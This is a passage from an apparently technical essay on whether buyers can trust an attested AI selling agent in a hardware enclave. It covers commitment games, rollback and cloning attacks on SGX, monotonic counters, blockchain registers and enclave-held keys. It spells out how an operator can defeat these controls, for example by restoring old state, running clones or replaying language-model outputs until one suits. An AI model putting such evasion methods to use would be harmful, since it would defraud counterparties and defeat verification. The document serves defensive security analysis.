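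Being unable to see inside the enclave would not restrain firm A. In the bargaining game, the principal wants new terms only after a low offer, so it matters that the principal cannot see the offer. In the dataset swap, firm A gains more from supplying junk whatever firm B does, so it doesn't need news from inside the enclave. It doesn't need anyone's agreement either. A human agent can hold the principal to the old contract, but a code upgrade, the software counterpart of renegotiation, needs the old program's consent only if someone has designed the system that way.

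The closest human parallel to attesting a program and then secretly changing it is a principal announcing a contract publicly and then renegotiating it in private. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that Caillaud and colleagues studied this case in 1995, with agents who learn something relevant to their payoffs after the renegotiation and may then quit. Whether the announcement still works as a commitment depends on the game, including whether more aggressive play by one side makes the other side more or less aggressive.

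### Seeing the first move through noise

Firm B might have some evidence about which program will act, but not certain evidence. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight doubt of this sort can destroy the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out his example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

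| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader does better with C whatever the follower plays, and the follower does best by matching the leader's move. If they choose at the same time, both therefore play C and each earns 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 5. Playing S is like letting the attested agent act, and playing C is like going around it.

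Now suppose the follower sees the leader's move through a signal that is right 99% of the time, and is certain that the leader plays S. The follower will treat a signal of C as an error and still play S. But if the follower plays S after either signal, the leader can switch to C and earn 6, so commitment to S is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning without randomising, has both players choosing C. Kim points out in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* that the argument works for any error rate above zero, because either signal can then occur even when the leader has played S.

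van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. With an error rate of ε, the example has another equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, or 99% of the time here. A follower who sees the signal S plays S. One who sees C has two explanations to weigh, an honest leader misreported (0.99 × 0.01) and a cheating leader correctly reported (0.01 × 0.99). They are equally likely, which leaves the follower indifferent between its two moves. It plays S with probability

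(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε),

about 49%, which is just enough forgiveness to make the leader indifferent too. The leader earns about 4.99 on average, against 5 with perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

People seem to play more like van Damme and Hurkens's leader than Bagwell's. In Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), students played a very similar game for five rounds, each time against a new opponent. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the commitment move in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. One reason a follower might act on an unlikely signal, Kim suggests, is that a sufficiently improbable signal could make it doubt that the leader kept to the plan at all.

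None of this makes a bare quote commit firm A. The noise in Bagwell's example comes from chance, and a leader who plays C cannot make the follower see S. But firm A can have a different program send the file while firm B still sees the same quote. The mixed equilibrium becomes relevant only once firm B has other evidence that changes when firm A substitutes a program.

The kind of error in that evidence matters. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, analyse a game in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. The leader earns 7 by committing. If it deviates, it earns 10 against a follower who saw nothing and 6 against one who saw the move. Commitment is an equilibrium without randomising when 7 ≥ 6p + 10(1 − p), or p is at least three quarters. The same formula gave a threshold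 of one half for the dataset swap. Missed observations make commitment harder to sustain, but Bagwell's argument does not apply to them because it requires false alarms that the follower can explain away. Firm B would therefore benefit especially from evidence that an honest firm A could never produce.

### When checking costs something

Firm B might be able to pay to find out which program will act. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, when observing the leader's move has a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as when the move can't be observed. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is sure of the leader's move won't pay to see it, and a leader whom nobody watches has no reason to stick to that move. Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, for instance if they usually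 choose the better option but sometimes err.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that the follower in such arguments is certain of the leader's behaviour, which hardly ever happens. If the follower has any uncertainty about the leader's preferences or rationality, it gains something by observing what the leader does. That objection has force here, since firm B asked for a quote because it did not know what firm A would do.

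In the dataset swap, suppose a check costs firm B k and always reveals a substitution before noon. Firm B plans to cooperate unless a check reveals one. If firm A substitutes with probability x, checking raises firm B's payoff from 0 to 1 in those cases, so its expected benefit is x. If firm B checks with probability y, firm A earns 3 by honouring its program and 5 − 4y by substituting. Both firms are indifferent when x = k and y = 1/2, so firm B checks half the time and firm A substitutes with probability k, which is one time in twenty if k = 0.05.

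Verifying the quote adds almost nothing to k. Nearly all of the cost comes from finding out whether firm A can send the file by another route. If firm B cannot find that out before noon, it has no check to buy.

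## Monotonic counters and the return to an earlier state

Security researchers call it a rollback when an operator restarts a program from an old saved state, as firm A did to erase a debt from its agent's memory. An operator can also use a rollback to sell something again after promising to sell it only once.

Suppose firm A's agent is selling one exclusive licence to a dataset. Firms B and C have read the agent's source code and checked an attestation quote showing that the agent runs it. The code accepts one offer and then refuses all others. On Monday the agent accepts firm B's offer of €40,000, records the sale and sends a signed acceptance. On Tuesday firm C offers €55,000. Firm A stops the agent, restarts it from the state it saved on Sunday and passes on firm C's offer. The agent finds no sale on record and accepts, so both buyers now hold a genuine acceptance from the program they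 inspected.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes the same trick with a bank account. An enclave holds a balance of 300 and pays out 100 and then 200. The operator restarts it with the first saved state, which resets the balance to 300, and the enclave pays another 100 to a third person.

### Why an old file passes for the newest

Sealing doesn't prevent a rollback, because the old file is genuine and unaltered. The agent could keep a hash of its latest state in its own memory and check the file against it, but it would lose the hash when the enclave stops, as Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*. After a restart, the program cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash, according to Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) in *Rollbaccine*.

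AI agents have this problem even without enclaves, since many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after an error. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Safe to Resume?* that the outside world does not roll back with the agent. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint just before a bank transfer it had already made. The agent repeated the payment in all 10 trials, but in none of 10 runs without a restore. The simulated bank rejected repeated reference numbers, but the restored agent generated a new one each time.

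### The counter protocol

The remedy is a number that survives restarts and that firm A can't lower. A monotonic counter is a protected number that can go up and never down, and the agent uses it like this:

1. When its state is about to change, the agent increases the counter and reads the new value.
2. It seals the new state together with that value and writes the file to disk. Only then does it send any message that depends on the change.
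3. After a restart, it opens the file that the operator supplies and compares the number inside with the counter. If they differ, it stops.

In the licence sale, with the counter at 7 on Sunday, this gives:

| Event | Counter | Number in the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday: the agent saves "no sale" | 7 | 7 | |
| Monday: the agent increases the counter | 8 | 7 | |
| Monday: the agent saves "sold to B" and accepts | 8 | 8 | Firm B has its acceptance |
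| Tuesday: restart from Sunday's file | 8 | 7 | The agent stops |
| Tuesday: restart from Monday's file | 8 | 8 | The agent refuses firm C |

Firm A is left with either an agent that has the sale on record or no agent. Chu and colleagues describe this kind of detection as turning a rollback into a denial of service. That is good enough for the licence, because a stopped agent can't sell twice. It doesn't help in the dataset swap by halves, because the agent stops instead of forgetting its debt, and firm B still gets nothing. So a counter is much better at supporting a promise not to do something than a promise to deliver.

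A counter also makes a quote more informative. Firm C could ask for a quote that covers the agent's sales record, but without a counter, that record might be an old version from Sunday.

A buyer should check in the source code that, in step 2, the agent forces the record onto the disk before sending its acceptance. If the agent sent the acceptance first, firm A could cut the power before the record reached the disk and lose the record without rolling anything back.

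### A crash between the two writes

If the power fails on Monday after the counter reaches 8 but before the new file reaches the disk, only Sunday's file exists, and it contains a 7. The agent will never start again, although firm A has done nothing wrong.

Reversing the two writes creates a worse problem. Suppose the agent saves "sold to B, 8" before increasing the counter. Firm A cuts the power between the two writes and restarts the agent from Sunday's file, which still matches the counter. The agent takes firm C's offer, saves "sold to C, 8", increases the counter to 8 and sends firm C its acceptance. Firm A then restarts the agent from the first file numbered 8, which now matches the counter too. The agent finds a sale to firm B on record and sends firm B an acceptance as well.

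The agent also cannot accept a file that is one step behind, because firm A would then claim a crash, supply Sunday's file, and present firm C's offer in place of firm B's.

Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, solve this by replacing the number with a summary of every request the program has received. The protected memory starts at h₀ = 0, and before handling the nth request rₙ the program stores

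hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ),

where ‖ joins two pieces of data. If Sunday's file carries h₇, firm B's offer changes the stored value to h₈ = Hash(h₇ ‖ B's offer). After a crash, the operator supplies Sunday's file and firm B's offer again. The agent recomputes the hash, gets h₈, and redoes the lost work. If firm A supplies firm C's offer instead, the hash comes out differently and the agent refuses.

The program must store the new hash before it starts processing the request. Otherwise firm A could observe how long the agent spent on an offer, cut the power, and try a different one. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, found this flaw in ElephantDP, an earlier defence for programs that compute statistics on private data. ElephantDP updated its counter after the computation, which controlled the release of results but let an operator repeat the computation without limit. MammothDP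 updates the hash first and, after a crash, reruns only the same input with the same random seed.

Replaying a request is harmless only if the program responds the same way each time, and Zheng and colleagues observe that language models often don't. Even with random sampling turned off, rounding on graphics processors can change the output between runs. If firm A could see the agent's answer to firm B's offer, it could crash the agent and replay the offer until the answer changed, and every replay would pass the hash check. Buyers would be safer if ordinary deterministic code made the final decision to accept or refuse. But if a language model advised that code, firm A might still rerun the model and pass on only the advice it liked.

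### Where the counter is kept

A counter is useful to firm B only if firm A can't reset it. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, can provide such a counter. Parno and colleagues report that the TPM specification requires the chip to support only one counter increase every five seconds, and that its permanent memory is expected to last for about 100,000 writes. A program that wrote to it every second would wear it out in under 28 hours. An agent that closed ten deals a day and wrote once per deal would take about 27 years to wear it out.

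Intel offered counters for SGX as well, stored in flash memory outside the processor. Matetic and colleagues found that increasing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and reading it took 60 to 140, and that the memory wore out after 1.05 million writes. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted every counter. How much firm A could gain by deleting the counters depends on whether its agent's code treats a missing counter as a sign of tampering or as a first start.

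These counters are now hard to find where people would most want them. Intel's support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* (last reviewed in 2021) states that Intel removed them from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its development kit, but kept them on Windows 10. Server hardware lacks the enclave that gave access to them. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) confirms that SGX programs in the cloud still have no hardware counters.

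Some cloud providers use a TPM instead, but the TPM and the enclave then have to authenticate each other. Swami (2017) warns in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* that otherwise an operator can swap the motherboard and restart the count.

A hardware counter also stays with its machine when a cloud program moves to another. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents TALOS, a system that transfers the counter value with the enclave's state and ends the process if the destination does not load it correctly.

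### Groups of machines that keep the count

Other machines can remember the number instead. In ROTE, the system that Matetic and colleagues built, an enclave on each machine keeps counters for the others. When firm A's agent changes its state, its machine sends the new counter value to the group and waits for enough of the others to store and confirm it. After a restart it asks the group for the latest value. A group of

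n = f + 2u + 1

machines tolerates f compromised machines and u unreachable ones, so four machines can cope with one of each. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, and hundreds of milliseconds when the machines were far apart.

To defeat the group, an attacker has to reset every machine in it to its initial state. Firm A can do this if it owns all four machines, and it wants to return to the initial state because nothing had been sold then. Firm B should therefore run one of the machines itself or insist that other parties run some of them.

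More recent systems recover the lost data as well as detecting the loss. Rollbaccine, from Chu and colleagues, copies disk writes to other machines and needs no changes to the program it protects. The program waits for writes it has marked as urgent to reach the backups, and the rest are copied in the background. This slowed most tests by no more than 19%, but a simulated mail server that constantly forced writes to disk lost 71% of its throughput. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) gives an algorithm by which a group of enclaves rebuilds its state without durable storage or trusted counters. It tolerates any number of them rolling back, provided this doesn't happen too often. Either approach would spare an honest firm A the permanent lockout after a crash, though neither can make a dishonest firm switch the agent back on.

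Brandenburger and colleagues rely on the clients, which in the licence sale are the buyers, to remember earlier operations. The enclave numbers each operation and keeps a running hash of the history. Each client stores the number and hash from its own last operation and sends them with its next request, and the enclave halts if they don't match its records. On Monday, firm B receives number 8 and hash h₈. On Tuesday, firm A rolls the agent back to its state before that operation, and the agent accepts firm C's offer, also as number 8. Firm C can't detect the rollback, because its own last operation is still in the restored history. But when firm B next contacts the agent, it sends number 8 with h₈, which doesn't match the agent's new hash for number 8, and the agent halts.

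By then both acceptances have been sent. Firm A might also keep the two versions of the agent separate indefinitely, showing each buyer only one. The protocol therefore lets each client see which operations a majority of clients have seen, which with two buyers means both. If firm C pays only once the protocol shows that firm B has seen the sale to firm C, firm A cannot collect from firm C by hiding that sale from firm B.

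A data store protected by this scheme ran at 72 to 98% of the speed of the same enclave store without protection, while one using an emulated hardware counter completed about 12 operations a second. The scheme requires more trust, however, because all clients must be honest, trust each other and share a key. An administrator creates the keys, and for firm B's purposes the administrator should not be firm A.

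### One counter and two running copies

All of these methods put the states of one history in order, but they don't by themselves count the running instances. Swami describes an attack that exploits this. A cloud provider runs an enclave that generates secret keys and encrypts them for storage. The encryption requires a number that never repeats, so the enclave takes one from a TPM's counter and checks the chip's signature on it. The provider starts two copies of the enclave and gives both the same signed value. Both copies verify the signature and then encrypt different keys with the same number, which can destroy the security of the encryption. The attack requires neither forging the signature nor turning the counter back. Swami adds that the problem might remain even if the chip and the enclave authenticated each other.

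Firm A can do the same with its licence. It starts two copies of the agent from Sunday's file while the counter still reads 7, and both find that the file matches it. The first receives firm B's offer, increases the counter to 8 and accepts. The second receives firm C's offer, increases the counter to 9 and accepts. Neither copy restarts, so neither compares its file with the counter again.

Stricter code would catch this, because the second copy would expect its increase to return 8 and, on getting 9, could stop before answering firm C. *Forking Attacks on SGX Applications are Real*, by Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, lists a related defence, in which each instance increases the counter when it starts and then checks periodically that nothing else has increased it. Developers do make mistakes with such code. In *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, Jangid,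 Chen and colleagues (2021) used a proof tool to find a flaw in how the blockchain project Hyperledger Sawtooth handled its counters. Briongos and colleagues found several programs whose counters stopped rollbacks but not clones.

Even flawless code can check only the counter it uses. Firm A could install a fresh copy of the agent on a second machine, with a new counter at 0 and no recorded sales, and send firm C there. Both agents would keep complete and accurate records of their own sales. Firm C could be sure that the second agent had not lost any of its records, but it still would not know about the sale to firm B.

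## Showing that only one copy is running

In the licence sale, firm C still worried about a second selling agent, started from scratch on another machine with its own counter. To rule that out, firm C would need instance exclusivity, which means that no second instance with the same identity is running. The opposite is cloning, where an operator runs several instances of one program and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

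"Only one copy" can mean three different things:

- One copy per verifier. Whoever checks the quotes has accepted exactly one instance. Others may be running, but this verifier does not deal with them.
- One copy per machine. No second instance is running on the same processor.
- One copy in the world. No second instance is running anywhere.

None of the tools below achieves the last of these. A guarantee of one copy per machine does little for firm C, because firm A owns several machines. A guarantee of one copy per verifier is useful if the buyers share a verifier. If firm B and firm C check quotes separately, each can accept exactly one agent, and firm A can still sell the licence twice. If both rely on the same service and ignore any agent it has not accepted, a second agent can run but won't find a buyer.

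### Why two copies on one machine look the same

With Intel's SGX, the operator cannot duplicate a running enclave together with its memory, because the processor records which enclave each encrypted memory page belongs to. But the operator can start the same program again with the same saved files, as often as the machine's resources allow.

The second instance has the same measurement as the first. It can also read the first one's sealed state, because the processor derives the sealing key from a machine secret and the enclave's identity, and the two instances share both. Briongos and colleagues point out that if a customer attests one instance and gives it a key, and the instance seals that key to disk, every clone on the machine can read it. They also report that Intel acknowledged that SGX has no mechanism for distinguishing such enclaves.

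The sealing key is different on each machine, so a clone on another machine cannot open the old files. This protects people only if the clone needs those files to do harm. A cloned payment program cannot spend without its saved balance, but a cloned selling agent can sell again without any old files.

In *No Forking Way*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2023) explain that copies sharing a machine and a counter cause trouble only if they run at the same time. A second agent started after the sale to firm B would have to load the file that records the sale.

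### A review of 72 applications

In January 2026, Briongos and colleagues published a review of how 72 SGX applications cope with rollbacks and clones. They took the applications from two curated lists of SGX papers and projects. They left out libraries and frameworks, since cloning needs a concrete program to copy. They also left out projects without proper design documents, which made up 55 of the 148 projects in the categories they considered.

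Cloning could break 14 of the 72, or about a fifth. Eleven had no protection against rollbacks or cloning. The other three used monotonic counters, which stopped rollbacks but not cloning.

The one-fifth figure probably understates the problem, because the review marks cloning as not applicable to 46 of the applications, including all seven machine-learning systems. More than half of the remaining 26 failed. Of the 12 that held up, 11 relied on a trusted outside party, usually a blockchain.

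The failures fall into three classes:

| Kind of application | Number that failed | What the client cannot learn from a quote |
|---|---|---|
| Data stores that keep essential records only in memory | 5 | Whether other clients are using the same instance |
| Programs that save their state for restarts | 7 | Whether another instance has started from the same state |
| Proxies that hide who asked for what | 2 | How many other people share the instance |

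In an example from the first class, two employees attest a customer database and both receive valid quotes, but from different instances, so neither sees the other's changes. Of the 14 databases and similar stores, 9 failed.

BI-SGX, a service for computing on private data, belongs to the second class and shows how a counter can be insufficient. Other researchers had found a flaw in it and proposed giving each stored item a unique index from a monotonic counter. However, the corrected program increased the counter in one step and read it in another, so two instances sharing the counter could read the same value and give two different items the same index.

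The proxies mix requests from many people so that the server cannot link a request to a person. If the operator gives each user a separate instance, every user still gets a correct answer, but their requests are not mixed with anyone else's, so the proxy no longer hides who sent them.

Briongos and colleagues describe their review as semi-manual. They worked from each project's published description, and 42 of the 72 projects had no complete open-source implementation. This method can miss vulnerabilities, and it apparently missed one in Phala, a blockchain platform for confidential programs. The review lists Phala as safe from cloning because of its ledger, but *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of the review's four authors, had already demonstrated a cloning attack on the platform. The projects came from two curated lists rather than a random sample,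 so the one-fifth figure is not a failure rate for enclaves in commercial use. They also left out attacks that only stop a service, which in the dataset swap would hurt firm B as much as a clone would.

### Keeping one machine to one copy

*Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the earlier defences, for a blockchain that works like a lottery. Each participant's enclave draws a random number, and the luckiest one adds the next block. Running extra copies would give a participant extra draws. If ten machines drew once each and one of them then started running ten copies, its chance of winning would rise from 1 in 10 to 10 in 19.

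Their program therefore increases a monotonic counter at startup and signs its result only if nothing has increased the counter since. They also mention a cruder test, in which the program tries to create all the counters SGX allows it, 256 at the time. If another copy already holds some, the attempt fails. Briongos and colleagues rate Proof of Luck as safe from cloning because it takes every counter at startup, though this leaves none for other applications on the same host. *The Forking Way*, however, lists Proof of Luck among the designs exposed to repeated draws.

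Even where the counters still exist, the limit is one draw per processor. Somebody who buys ten machines gets ten draws, which the design allows because taking over the blockchain would still require a majority of the processors. Milutinovic and colleagues also describe how outsiders could do the counting. SGX can sign quotes under a pseudonym that stays the same whenever the same processor signs for the same block, so other participants can discard the duplicates. Firm C could use such pseudonyms to discover that two quotes came from one machine, but if the pseudonyms differed, it could not tell from them whether firm A owned both machines.

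CloneBuster, a tool Briongos and colleagues built in 2023, detects copies without a counter. It relies on the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. Each protected program fills a group of cache slots with its own data, then repeatedly times how long it takes to reread that data. Copies of the same program use the same group, so they keep pushing each other's data out of the cache, which makes rereading noticeably slower.

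On the test machine, each set of slots in the cache held 16 blocks of data. If each copy of a program fills 12 of them, two copies need 24 and must collide. If each copy fills six, two copies fit but three do not, so the same method can permit two copies and detect a third. A hostile operating system might try to keep the copies apart, since it controls four of the address bits that determine where data lands in the cache. Those bits give 16 possible places, and CloneBuster monitors all of them.

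CloneBuster detects copies accurately within its scope. It reached an F1 score of 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 beside a busy video encoder, given a long enough series of readings. The F1 score combines missed copies and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. CloneBuster added about 800 lines of code and slowed the test programs by 4 to 5% on average.

A hostile operating system can still trigger a false alarm by filling the same slots, which might stop the program but would not hide a clone. A more serious limit is that the program needs to know the layout of the processor's cache, and whoever runs the machine could misreport the processor model. Briongos and colleagues state that they did not design CloneBuster to counter a malicious cloud provider, and argue that a rational provider would not risk its reputation by lying about its processors. Firm A, running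 its own server, might well take that risk. But it doesn't need to lie, because it can run the clone on another machine, which has a separate cache. The detection probability d from the dataset swap is therefore close to 1 for a clone on the same machine and 0 for a clone on another.

A per-machine limit is worth more when the second copy would need something that cannot leave the machine, such as a key in sealed state. PALÆMON, a service that stores passwords and keys for other programs, combines the two. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, run it inside an enclave and identify each installation by a public key, whose private half stays in sealed storage on that machine. To stop two instances from running with the same key, PALÆMON compares a hardware counter c with a version number v in its own database:

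1. At startup it checks that v = c, and exits if they differ.
2. It increases c and checks that the result is v + 1. A higher result means that another instance has started at the same moment, so it exits.
3. It serves requests, with c now one ahead of v.
4. During an orderly shutdown it increases v, so that the two match again.

While one instance is running, any other fails the check in step 1. The counter advances only once per start, so a slow counter hardly matters, and PALÆMON can record changes about 100,000 times as fast as SGX's own counters would allow. The drawback is the familiar lockout after a crash, because v stays behind the counter. Gregor and colleagues accept that their design treats a crash as an attack. Firm A could set up a second PALÆMON from scratch, but it would have a different public key, and anyone who knew the first key would notice.

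### Accepting one copy and ignoring the rest

In SinClave, Gregor and colleagues make the approved instance different from all the others instead of trying to find copies. Before launch, the verifier issues a one-time token. The host then puts the token and the verifier's cryptographic identity in an extra page of the enclave. Because this page counts towards the enclave's measurement, the measurement is unique to that instance.

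The verifier can predict that measurement without rehashing the whole program. It keeps the intermediate hash from just before the extra page and finishes the calculation from there, which takes 32 microseconds. When the instance presents its quote, the verifier marks the token as used and sends the instance its configuration and secrets. A second enclave built with the same token would have the right measurement, but the verifier would reject it.

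Fetching the extra page added about 26 milliseconds to each launch. Over whole workloads, SinClave's overhead was 1.03% for a simple Python program, 2.49% for image classification and 13.2% for training an image model.

None of this limits how many copies run. If the extra page is empty, a host can start the enclave any number of times, and Gregor and colleagues call this a common enclave. SinClave therefore provides one copy per verifier, so the choice of verifier matters. SGX will not start an enclave without a signature on its exact measurement, so the verifier must hold the developer's signing key to approve each new enclave. In the licence sale, firm A would have to trust a service with its signing key, and the buyers would have to trust that service not to issue a second token.

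Some applications need several copies, for speed or as backups, and a verifier can limit how many run. Soriente, Karame and colleagues present ReplicaTEE in *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*. ReplicaTEE starts copies of a customer's program and supplies their secrets while the customer is offline. The paper gives the example of a password service that allows three guesses per account; ten separate copies would allow thirty.

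ReplicaTEE records every start in storage spread over several servers and refuses further starts once the program reaches its maximum. The storage can tolerate one compromised server out of three, or two out of five. Starting a copy took about 270 milliseconds, nearly all of it for attestation.

Stopping copies is harder because ReplicaTEE cannot detect whether the host has shut one down. It therefore gives each copy a lease. The copy's own code should stop the copy if ReplicaTEE doesn't renew the lease before it expires, but this is only as reliable as the enclave's clock.

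### Registers on a blockchain

Buyers who have never met could use a public register as a shared verifier, and a blockchain can maintain one without anyone in charge. Narrator, a system that protects other enclaves against rollbacks and clones, uses a blockchain to keep its own enclaves unique. According to Briongos and colleagues, each Narrator enclave hashes its sealing key at startup and looks for the hash on the blockchain. If the hash is missing, the enclave writes it there and joins the group. If the hash is already there, a copy on the same machine has joined before, so the new enclave stops. This check catches a second copy on the same machine because both copies have the same sealing key, but it doesn't catch copies on different machines.

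Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain platforms that use enclaves and found five open to attack, four through cloning and one through both cloning and rollback. Three of the five (Ten, Phala and the Secret Network) were ready for production use. The paper, published at the security conference NDSS in 2025, explains several ways a ledger can fail to guarantee that only one copy is running.

Bitcoin's ledger sometimes splits temporarily into two versions, when two valid blocks appear at the same height. One machine could then run two Narrator enclaves, each registered in a version that does not list the other. Wilde and colleagues recommend that enclaves include the height and hash of the latest block in their answers, so clients can tell which version an answer came from.

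An enclave's ledger may also be outdated, because the enclave receives new blocks through its host, which can withhold them. Either the enclave must be connected to at least one honest node, or its clients must be connected to one and compare the block height in each answer with the height they know.

Phala had a related flaw. For speed, it lets users query an enclave directly without recording the query on the ledger. A copy cut off from new blocks would answer from old data, and its answer did not include the block height, which might have revealed the problem. The Secret Network had a similar flaw. Wilde and colleagues confirmed the Phala attack on a local test network and reported all three problems to the developers.

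Even if a ledger correctly fixes the order of a program's inputs, the operator can run several copies on the same input and publish whichever result it prefers if the program also draws random numbers. In Ten, chance partly determines which machine proposes the next batch of transactions, and running extra copies improved a machine's odds. With a negotiating agent built on a language model, firm A could run twenty copies at once and forward the reply that suited it best, without having to crash the agent and replay an offer.

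Wilde and colleagues address this with an ephemeral identity. Each instance creates a new key pair when it starts and signs its output with the private key, which it never saves. If everyone has agreed beforehand which public key counts, the other nineteen replies are worthless. But somebody has to maintain the list of valid keys and, because a crash destroys the private key, replace the old instance's entry with the new one's. Whoever approves replacements can decide which agent speaks for firm A.

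Ledgers are also slow. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and Ethereum every twelve seconds. Either is fast enough to register a selling agent once, but an agent that had to record every message in a negotiation would spend most of its time waiting.

### When the owner wants the second copy

Most of these tools protect a program's owner from the machine's operator. In SinClave's threat model, the developer, the signer and the user are all benign, and the adversary controls the host. Soriente and colleagues worry about malware that has infected a cloud provider's systems. An owner facing these threats wants only one copy to run and will choose settings that enforce this. But firm A owns the selling agent, probably runs the machine as well, and stands to gain from a second copy. Each tool's usefulness here therefore depends on how much of it firm A controls.

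| Tool | What it limits | If firm A wants a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Luck | Copies on one machine | Firm A uses another machine |
| CloneBuster | Copies on one machine | Firm A uses another machine |
| PALÆMON | Running instances with one key | Firm A needs a new key, which buyers can notice |
| SinClave | Instances that one verifier accepts | The limit holds if someone else runs the verifier |
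| ReplicaTEE | Copies that one service starts | The limit holds if someone else sets the maximum |
| Ledger register of agents | Entries on a shared list | The limit holds if all buyers check the list and firm A cannot add to it alone |

In ReplicaTEE, Soriente and colleagues suggest that the application's owner may set the maximum number of copies. That is sensible for a company guarding its own password service, but here the limit would not constrain firm A, which could raise it from one to two.

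PALÆMON comes closest to what firm C needs, since Gregor and colleagues designed it assuming that no single developer, administrator or other insider is trustworthy. Each application has a policy that can list the permitted programs and machines, and a board of stakeholders must approve any change to it. If up to f members might be dishonest, the policy can require f + 1 approvals, so that at least one comes from an honest member. Some members can also have a veto.

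One of the cases that guided the design resembles the licence sale. A software company lets a customer train a limited number of models with its program, but the customer runs the computers and might restore an earlier state to train more. The limit binds the customer, as operator, for the software company's benefit. A similar policy could release firm A's selling key to only one program on one machine, and firm A could not add a second machine without the board's approval. But firm C may not have been looking for data when the board formed, in which case it would have to trust members it did not choose.

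A board can control the copies of a program that it knows about. None of these tools would stop firm A from running a different program, because they all recognise a copy by its identity. CloneBuster assigns different programs to different cache slots so that they do not set off each other's alarms. Narrator's blockchain entry depends on the enclave's identity as well as the machine. If firm A changed one byte of its selling agent, both checks would treat the result as an unrelated program.

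Firm C could reject the altered agent, since its quote would show the wrong measurement. But proving that the attested agent is the only copy would not stop the script that uploads junk in the dataset swap. It also would not stop Firm A's sales director from signing a second exclusive licence on paper while the agent correctly refuses every new offer. Firm C is safe from a second licence only if a valid licence requires something that the agent has and the sales director does not.

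## Keys and accounts that only the attested instance controls

The attested instance can be the only holder of a private signing key. Suppose the buyers agree that a licence to the dataset is valid only if it is signed with a particular key, and only the selling agent's enclave holds that key. Firm A can then run any number of other programs, but none of them can produce a valid licence. The sales director can still sign a paper, but no buyer who knows the rule will pay for it.

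Under this rule the agent has a key-bound identity, meaning only acts signed with a particular key count as the agent's. In the architecture described in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, for example, an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key. An organisation checks each request before running any of its own agents and refuses those that come without a key.

But anyone can make a key pair on a laptop, so such an identity shows nothing about the program behind it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of how organisations manage machine identities, warns that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Firm C therefore also needs key exclusivity, meaning that only the attested instance can use the key.

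### Making the key inside the enclave

The construction adds little to an ordinary attestation:

1. The agent starts inside the enclave and generates a key pair there.
2. It gives the processor a hash of the public key together with firm C's nonce, and the processor signs both along with the measurement.
3. Firm C checks the quote and reads the source code, looking at every line that touches the private key. The code must never write the key to a log, a backup or a network connection, and it must sign only what the agent itself has decided.
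4. From then on, firm C rejects any licence without that key's signature.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that puts the key of an encrypted connection into an attestation quote. A signing key can be included in the same way.

Firm C's conclusion depends on both the quote and the source code. The quote shows that the measured program supplied this public key. The source code shows that the program supplies only a key it has just generated and never releases the matching private key. Together they imply that nobody else has the private key.

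If the program accepts a key from outside, that reasoning fails. Firm A could make the key on its own server, load it into the enclave and keep a copy. Even if it deleted the server's copy in front of witnesses, it could still have another elsewhere. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that once someone has disclosed a key, nobody can ever prove that it is exclusive. Firm A would have to generate a new key inside the enclave and transfer whatever the old key controlled to the new one.

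Firm A may be able to use a key even if it cannot copy it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-backed agent credentials, distinguishes these cases in its assurance levels. At the middle level, secure hardware such as a TPM holds the key, but nothing isolates the software on the host. Firm A couldn't extract the key from the chip, but its software might be able to make the chip sign a second licence. Firm C needs the highest level, where a trusted execution environment holds the key and isolates the agent's code, and the hardware measures the software that runs the agent.

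The same design treats the language model as untrusted. The model can request an action, but a separate process checks the request against the agent's mandate and signs it. A selling agent would benefit from a similar division. If ordinary code enforces the one-sale rule and controls the key, firm A gains nothing by getting the model to request a second sale.

### Which routes the key closes

An exclusive key affects firm A's five ways around its attested program differently:

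| Firm A's route | With an exclusive key |
|---|---|
| A substitute makes the decisive move | Closed, because the substitute cannot sign |
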